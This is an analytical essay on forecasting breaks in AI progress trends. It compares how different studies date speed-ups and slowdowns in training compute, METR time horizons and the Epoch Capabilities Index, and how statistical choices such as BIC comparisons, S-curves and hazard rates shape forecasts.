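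Even for jumps, the survey's rate depends on judgment. The researchers chose trends they expected to contain discontinuities, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. The rate also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The tonnage of British warships had eleven discontinuities of ten years or more measured against straight or exponential trends, and none against a hyperbolic curve that was already accelerating.

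### Which past trends count as similar

Forecasting from any of these counts requires deciding which past trends resemble the one being forecast. More data on processors can't solve this reference-class problem. US productivity had three switches between 1947 and 2019, which implies a 19% chance of a break within five years. The six breaks that Pesaran and colleagues found in Treasury bill rates imply a 45% chance, close to the 39% from processors, but most of those six breaks were changes in volatility.

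A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, shows that the base rate of discontinuities depends on how a case is defined. The survey's base rate was 32%. The commenter checked it against cases that AI Impacts had also investigated, and found discontinuities in 42% of them. But many of the cases were broad categories, such as robotics, that contain many technologies. A category counts as discontinuous if any technology in it jumps, so the rate for a single technology should be much lower.

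The break rate can also be measured per doubling instead of per calendar year. Processor performance doubled about 16 times between 1978 and 2018, so four breaks amount to one for every four doublings. At METR's estimated pace of one doubling every 207 days, the time horizon would double almost nine times in five years. If the break rate is constant per doubling, as it might be when growth uses up a limited resource such as power, the processor record implies an 89% chance of a break in those five years, compared with 39% if the rate is constant per calendar year.

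A forecaster can avoid some of these choices by using only AI trends, such as the computing power used to train AI models. But those records are much shorter than the processor series.

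## Compute used to train AI: disputed dates for the same breaks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Estimates go back to the 1950s, though few of the AI models they cover are from before 2010. Researchers agree that growth sped up between 2010 and 2012 but disagree about whether it slowed between 2015 and 2020, even though their datasets include many of the same AI models.

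### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a post better known as "AI and Compute", estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, had used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In the trend it fitted to 15 well-known AI systems, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI later added older systems back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The slope ratio for the 2012 break is therefore about 7, compared with 1.9 for the largest speed-up in processors.

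OpenAI attributed the fast growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to end the trend eventually, but warned against being confident that this would happen soon.

The trend had just ended. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

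### A third era, or a group of expensive models

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems, most of them highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. They divided the record into three eras:

| Period | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) |
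| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |

The slope ratio for the first break is about 3.7, half of OpenAI's figure. Starting the second era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time by only 0.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 partly because researchers were already training large models on GPUs before AlexNet.

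The third era is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues proposed that from late 2015, starting with the first AlphaGo, companies began a separate series of models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. If so, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came partly from mixing two series. As evidence, they found that compute for regular-scale models kept growing at nearly the same pace, doubling every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards. They also saw a sharp change in funding, with an outside estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero.

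Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They listed 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group. Splitting any wide scatter of points by height produces an upper and a lower group, even if all the points come from one trend. A lower threshold raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 but lengthened their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. This shows that the slope is fairly stable, but not that the large-scale models are a distinct group. Sevilla and colleagues said they weren't confident in the distinction.

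In their figures, compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to December 2017 and every 4.5 months from then to February 2022, yet a single line through the whole period gives 5.7 months, slower than either part. This can happen because the two lines don't meet. The first ends at about $10^{21}$ FLOP, and the second begins at about $5\times10^{19}$, twenty times lower. A model that forces the lines to meet has to fit this drop by changing its slopes, so the estimated size of the break depends on whether the model allows a jump in level.

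### One database with and without a break

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) repeated the analysis with more than three times as many estimates. It compared a model with a constant growth rate to one in which the rate changes, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Half the difference between two models' scores approximates the logarithm of the odds between them.

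For all notable AI models since 2010, the scores favoured constant growth by about 22 to 1. For AI models among the ten largest when released, they favoured a slowdown around 2018 by about 35,000 to 1, even after Epoch AI removed two AlphaGo systems as outliers. The first result is fragile, because the slowdown or speed-up model scored best in 42% of resampled data sets. The second held in every resample. Both can be right, since compute growth can slow for the largest training runs while the average project continues to catch up.

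*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) finds the same pattern using only models with at least a tenth of the previous record's compute. A line with a slowdown fitted these models far better than a straight line.

| Analysis | Models | Start of slower growth | Growth a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyzhov | Largest runs | 2018 | under 1.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | none | 4.1 times |
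| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | late 2015 | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI | All notable models | none | 4.1 times |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, with AlphaGo outliers | 2018 | 3.3 times |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, without them | 2018 | 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0 times |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The number of top models counted matters much less. When Epoch AI varied it from five to twenty, estimated growth since 2010 stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year.

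The start and end dates matter more. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, because these models started small and caught up with the largest systems. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have estimated 3.2-fold annual growth for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. Projecting forward from GPT-3 at these two rates gives about $8\times10^{24}$ to $7\times10^{25}$ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

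The disagreement about 2018 affects the hazard estimate more than the estimate of the current growth rate. One break since 1952 implies a 7% chance of another within five years, and two imply 13%. A forecaster who accepts the 2018 slowdown and counts only the years since 2010 has one break in 16 years, which implies a 27% chance.

### Growth up to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. The fitted trend therefore shows no slowdown since 2020.

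But a six-year average can hide a recent change. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. If the record had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have reached $2.5\times10^{27}$ FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute.

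OpenAI's models alone would suggest an earlier break. Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a decision to put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, and to use a smaller model. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's main models would have recorded a fall in 2025 that the wider series doesn't show.

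Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the supply for a while, because the leading companies use only part of the world's AI compute and can take a larger share.

### A forecast made in 2018

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee in 2018 that the company expected the 3.4-month doubling trend to last five more years. A forecaster who extended that trend from mid-2018, starting from AlphaGo Zero's $1.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, would have predicted 17.6 doublings in five years, or 205,000-fold growth to $3.3\times10^{28}$ FLOP. GPT-4, the largest model with a compute estimate by mid-2023, used only about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo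 Zero, so the forecast would have been about 1,600 times too high.

Now suppose that the forecaster adds a 10% yearly chance, taken from the processor record, that growth returns to one doubling every two years:

| Trend slows at the start of | Probability | Largest run after five years, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10.0% | $9\times10^{23}$ |
| Year 2 | 9.0% | $7\times10^{24}$ |
| Year 3 | 8.1% | $6\times10^{25}$ |
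| Year 4 | 7.3% | $5\times10^{26}$ |
| Year 5 | 6.6% | $4\times10^{27}$ |
| No break | 59.0% | $3.3\times10^{28}$ |

The median is still $3.3\times10^{28}$, but the forecast now gives a 19% chance to a run no larger than GPT-4's. If the forecaster instead used the hazard from the compute series, one break in 59 years, that chance would be 3%. The hazard model would have given the actual outcome a higher probability, but it would not have improved the central forecast.

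Costs were more informative. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest training run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, the largest run would cost $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, within 3.7 to 4.6 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US output, within five to six years. No company could therefore have kept up the trend for five years without much cheaper hardware.

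If the forecaster assumes that the trend lasts at most four years, the 59% probability of "no break" moves to year 5, and the median falls to $4\times10^{27}$, still about 200 times too high. Carey had described the cost limits as upper bounds, and growth slowed when the largest run cost about 1/2,000 of the limit for a company.

The cause of the 2018 slowdown is still uncertain. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so they could grow quickly until runs above about $10^{22}$ FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested chip shortages, engineering difficulties, limited budgets and undisclosed models as possible reasons for slower growth in large-scale models.

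### Money, power, chips and lead times

When a trend is steep, the latest date at which it could break is fairly easy to calculate. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the think tank CSET, extended the 3.4-month doubling trend until a single training run would cost more than US GDP. The trend would reach that point in June 2026 if computing prices stayed constant, and only eleven months later if compute per dollar doubled every two years. By December 2025, a single run on the same trend would have needed every data-centre GPU for three years. Ten times as many GPUs would have delayed this by only a year.

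At slower growth rates, the date is less certain and depends more on judgment. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* extrapolates past growth to forecast that the most expensive training run will pass $233 billion in 2032, with a 90% interval from 2031 to 2036. It then adjusts for an expected slowdown and for biases in the data, with some adjustments based on intuition, which moves the date to 2040 and widens the interval to 2033 to 2062.

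Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a very large data centre or power plant two to three years, and building a new advanced chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, so investors who want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next must wait longer each time. Epoch AI calculated that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It still expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because companies could devote a larger share of their compute to training.

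The predicted slowdown hasn't yet appeared in spending. In September 2025 Epoch AI put growth in OpenAI's compute spending at about 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gave threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Companies can't outgrow the world supply indefinitely, though. A company with a tenth of the world's AI compute would have half in about three and a half years if its compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), Epoch AI expects the top companies' growth to depend more directly on total production once they hold a much larger share. If growth in training compute then slowed from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the slope ratio would be 0.57.

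Growth in training compute could break when training runs stop getting longer. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months by around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029), after which extending them further would make little economic sense. If nothing replaces this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, a slope ratio of 0.79 on a log scale. Over the five years from the end of 2026, a fixed trend gives 3,125-fold growth, while a slowdown at the end of 2027 gives about 810-fold. Companies could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster.

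### Modelling the cause or using a constant hazard

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla tried the first approach in *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* (2022). They adapted Carey's cost calculation and ran 10,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn date for the end of fast growth. They gave 75% weight to fast growth lasting about 8 more years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18 years. Their median for the largest training run in 2025 was $8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, with a 95% interval up to $1.4\times10^{26}$. Grok 4 used more than three times the upper end of that interval. The simulated trend could slow but not speed up, and its doubling time came from the wider set of models rather than the largest ones.

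A known cause is still more useful than a constant hazard when it sets a firm limit, because a constant hazard leaves some probability on futures that nobody could pay for. But the break often comes years before the limit, as it did in 2018, so a forecaster also needs a general hazard for unidentified causes. Each simulation can draw a date for each known limit and another from the general hazard, then change the growth rate at each date by an amount suited to the cause.

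In each simulation, the date when compute reaches a limit should also depend on its growth rate. If costs and supply allow at most 100 times more compute, it reaches that limit in 2.6 years when growing 6 times a year and in 3.3 years when growing 4 times a year. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* argued similarly about OpenAI's original trend that if compute had grown faster than people thought, its growth was also less sustainable than they thought. A simulation that draws the growth rate and the break date independently will produce too many futures in which growth is both very fast and long-lasting.

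## METR's time horizon: a break or a curve

METR's time horizon measures what an AI model can do, rather than an input such as training compute. The time horizons of leading models have grown faster since about 2024. Analysts have interpreted the same few dozen data points as a break between two straight trends, a smooth acceleration, or the steep part of an S-curve.

### From test runs to a time horizon

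Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in the first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The tasks ranged from choosing which file probably contains a password, which takes a developer seconds, to research problems that take eight hours or more. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then had AI models attempt them.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

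$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical on a log scale, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

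METR then fits its trend line to the leading models' horizons. The first step doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend isn't built into the horizons.

### Seven months, then about four

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Only six models supported that hint, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its suite, with 228 tasks, and estimated the doubling times again:

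| Models released | First suite (95% interval) | Version 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) makes the slope 1.5 times as steep as the 196-day trend, and one of 89 days makes it 2.2 times as steep. The real change was probably larger, because the 196-day trend includes the fast years.

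Some of the difference between the two suites' results comes from the tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

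The choice of trend line already mattered for forecasts of 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra based her forecast on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the pace had increased, and put her 80th percentile at 40. The 131-day doubling time would have given about 42 hours, close to the working week that METR reported in November.

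### How far to trust the scale

The task suite has repeatedly been too easy for the newest models. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because so few tasks were hard enough to test it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with version 1.1. The November suite has much longer tasks, though Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the times humans need to complete them as estimates.

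METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1. If its estimates were too high by the same factor for every task, all horizons would shift together and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. The leading horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, or one doubling every 3.3 months. If people needed only six hours for the "12-hour" tasks, the doubling time would be 4.6 months. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that such errors could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

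*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is good evidence that random timing errors didn't create the trend. The check couldn't cover the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a systematic error that could make the doubling time wrong.

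Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses data on 26 AI models and lets difficulty vary flexibly with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in late 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025. Leading models therefore moved through the easier range just when the trend seemed to speed up. This could explain part of the apparent break in 2024, but not the fast growth from one hour to 12 that followed.

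A faster trend on these tasks also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress on other work. Kwa notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October. Those ratios involve a conversion from another index, so they don't directly test METR's measurements.

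### One line or two

An analysis posted on an online forum compared a single straight line with two joined lines, using the models that led the field when released. It scored both with the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of data points and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. The second line adds two parameters, a new slope and a break date. With 15 models, each parameter costs $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$ points, so two lines win only if they reduce the sum of squared errors by more than 30%.

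The two-line model did better, with a break in February or March 2024. It still looked clearly better when the analyst removed a random fifth of the models and refitted both versions, repeating this a few thousand times. Half of the estimated break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, although 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. METR's list of leading models includes none released between November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so most of these dates fall in a gap with no data.

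Any two of these reduced samples share about 80% of their models. The exercise shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual models, but it can't show whether a different set of tasks would have produced the same break.

BIC ranks only the models the analyst supplies. Two lines can score better than one even when the true path is a smooth curve, because they can approximate its bend. So the result is evidence that the pace changed, but not that it changed on a particular date. BIC also counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, without a correction like Hansen's for having searched for the date. It also treats the horizons as exact and independent, although METR estimated them all from largely the same tasks.

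Converting a BIC comparison into probabilities also assumes that the two models were equally likely beforehand. One commenter suggested starting from odds such as four to one in favour of a single line. A six-point BIC advantage for two lines would then multiply their odds by $e^{3} \approx 20$, making the odds five to one in their favour. A forecaster who started at 40 to one against a break would still favour a single line by two to one.

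### Four curves through the same points

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaces METR's two steps with one Bayesian model. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, whereas the reanalysis estimates each task's difficulty together with each AI model's ability. It tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. If ability grows in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off.

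On version 1.1 data, the four fitted about equally well by a score that measures how well each predicts results left out of the fit. Their forecasts were far apart:

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
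| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A horizon of 125 working years is 1,500 times as long as a one-month horizon, or 10.6 more doublings. Those doublings take nearly four years on average under the linear trend and about two under the quadratic. A forecaster who chose the linear trend would give less than a 3% chance of reaching the 125-year horizon before June 2031, whereas the quadratic's average date for reaching it is December 2029. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within one trend shape, and is too narrow even for that because the model treats the human times as exactly known.

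METR staff replied that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that, over the whole period, a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. When the analyst added the older models, the four scores were still close, but the data now had a visible kink that a smooth curve didn't fit well. The analyst considered fitting two lines with a break but didn't. The BIC analysis tested a break against a straight line, and this one tested curves against a straight line, so neither tested a break against a curve. Epoch AI later compared eight shapes, including breaks, on its own index.

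The replies also disputed a claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's figure for the newest model was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and five for a random task. The random-task figure is lower because very hard tasks reduce the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR suspected that it was so low because it included noise from guesses about how long tasks take humans. Using 80% success on a random task instead of 50% moves the average predicted date for reaching a 125-year horizon by one year under the quadratic trend and two under the linear trend. The choice between those trends moves the date by at least as much.

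### S-curves and the next breakthrough

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling, to 15 leading models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve reached its midpoint, half the height of its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. Leading models then had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the fit implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

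Later models quickly passed this ceiling. METR had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. In December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues didn't include, at 4 hours 49 minutes, though the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed in February, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling.

The close fit had been weak evidence from the start. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR measures them on a log scale. In squared minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 20% counts about 40 times as much as predicting twice GPT-4's five-minute horizon, so the last few models largely determined the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison with METR's exponential wasn't fair, and presented their work as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. On its live page,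 METR objects more generally that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

Their second model separates two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r).$$

Here $b$ is the ability of the base model and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, in which a model is trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Both follow sigmoids, and $r$ is included only for models with reasoning switched on. The estimated midpoint was November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

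A product of sigmoids can look like steady exponential growth for a long time. Each sigmoid adds a constant amount to the product's growth rate well before its midpoint and almost nothing well after it. The product of five equally steep sigmoids would start at five times the growth rate of one, then slow to four times, three times and so on as each passes its midpoint. With a fixed set of technologies, growth on a log scale can therefore only slow down. It speeds up in the model only when a new technology arrives, as reasoning did in late 2024.

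This model agreed with METR's exponential until July 2026 and then predicted a plateau. Continuing the seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about six hours for July. The reasoning term could at most double after its midpoint, so the plateau should be around 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is more than three times that. The November suite isn't strictly comparable, but the previous change of suite moved individual estimates by much less than this gap.

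The broader claim, that growth will end unless another breakthrough comes, is harder to test, because if growth continues, one can always say that a breakthrough came. One candidate is AI that does AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Forecasting with S-curves therefore requires a hazard for the next breakthrough and a distribution for its size, just as forecasting with breaks does.

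### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

*METR Time Horizons* accepts the break but expects it to reverse. It argues that companies at first used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Once this training takes up a large share of the total computing power, the amount used for it can grow only as fast as the total does.

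Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of training compute and grows 25-fold a year, while total compute grows fivefold, as Epoch AI estimates. Reinforcement learning's share would rise to 5% after one year and 25% after two, and would reach 100% before the end of the third. After that, its compute could grow only fivefold a year, a slope ratio of 0.5. If the time horizon's growth slowed in proportion, its doubling time would go from 3.5 months back to seven, which is the slowdown the post predicts for 2026 or 2027. The earlier gains would remain, and two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

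The timing only partly supports this argument. The estimated break came in early 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September. Commenters on the BIC analysis suggested that companies were already using reinforcement learning on coding problems by then, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* added that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. That is weak support, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements.

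METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown, but a trend fitted over several years would hardly register a recent one. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 40 hours by November suggests a doubling time of up to five and a half months, which is between the old pace and the new. Measured from the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, the horizon doubled about every three months, but measured from the high end, it fell. The prediction also covers another year.

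### One past, several input distributions

Suppose, as a simplification, that METR's time horizon doubled 1.7 times a year from 2019 to early 2024 and 3.3 times a year since, for a total of about 18 doublings by late 2026. A smooth curve whose pace rises steadily from about 0.7 doublings a year at the start of 2019 to 3.8 now gives the same total. If both start at the same level, they are never more than 1.4 doublings apart. Since early 2024 the gap has been no more than about half a doubling, which is smaller than METR's usual error bars of about one doubling in each direction.

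Over the next three years, the readings lead to very different growth:

| Reading of the past | What a simulation has to draw | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Break in 2024, none since | Present pace; date and size of the next break | about 1,000 times if no break comes |
| Smooth acceleration | Present pace; how fast it rises | about 9,400 times |
| Temporary boost | Present pace; date of the return to seven months | about 110 times if it returns after one year |
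| S-curve now at its midpoint | Ceiling; date and size of the next breakthrough | at most 2 times without a breakthrough |

If METR's series has a break, the forecaster should estimate the present pace only from models released since 2024. This leaves fewer data points and a wider distribution, and it doesn't help predict the next break. The series would have one break in slightly under eight years. That is close to the earlier example of one break in seven years, where the chance of another within five years was 64% or 30%, depending on the prior. The only break available for estimating the size of the next one is a speed-up, whereas the reinforcement-learning argument implies a slowdown.

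A smooth curve needs no hazard rate for breaks, but the effect of its second parameter, the yearly rise in pace, compounds. In the example, the pace rises by 0.4 doublings a year each year. From the same present pace, the horizon would grow about 5,000-fold in three years if that figure were 0.2, and about 33,000-fold if it were 0.8. The reanalysis also included a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at some date, but the data barely changed the prior for that date.

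The simulation should first draw one of the four readings, then the inputs that reading needs. With equal weights, a quarter of its futures would follow an S-curve and a quarter would accelerate. Drawing a single growth rate, even from a wide distribution, would produce only futures with a constant pace, and none that start fast and then stall. The readings' scores in the reanalysis are close, so forecasters have little reason to move far from their initial weights.

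## The Epoch Capabilities Index: how soon a speed-up can be detected

The analyses of METR's data looked for a break that had already happened, but a forecaster also needs to know how soon a method would detect a new break and how often it would report one that never happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured both with simulated data. The paper's method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of AI capability.

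### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark usually covers only a year or two of progress. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and neither score shows how far apart two models are. The index deals with this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

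$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

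Suppose that an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one. Model B scores 88% on the easy one, so it is 20 points above A. B scores 12% on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 20 points above B. If model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is 40 points above A, although A and C never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't build in any particular trend over time.

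The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. The same models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's units, so one of those units is about 24 points on the index. Leading models gained 0.55 units a year on average (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points.

### Detecting a doubling in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could reveal a speed-up by simulating histories with a known pace of progress. In one, capability grew steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They added random noise and gave each simulated model a score on only some of the benchmarks.

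They then tried to recover the break from the scores alone. They estimated the index, picked out the leading models and fitted two joined lines, with the break date left free. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope divided by the first exceeded a threshold such as 2.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, and the size of the acceleration made little difference.

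The speed of detection is plausible given the assumptions. If a model series that normally gains 0.55 units a year doubles its pace, it gains an extra 0.14 units in three months. In one of the paper's examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, so the extra gain is nearly three times the typical error for one model.

A gradual speed-up would take longer to detect. Epoch AI notes that the test covers only a single sudden break and that real accelerations might be more continuous. If the pace rose steadily and doubled over a year, the extra gain after three months would be an eighth as large as after a sudden doubling, and it would take about eight and a half months to reach 0.14 units.

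### What an alarm is worth

The method also falsely detected accelerations in simulated histories with a constant pace. The false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

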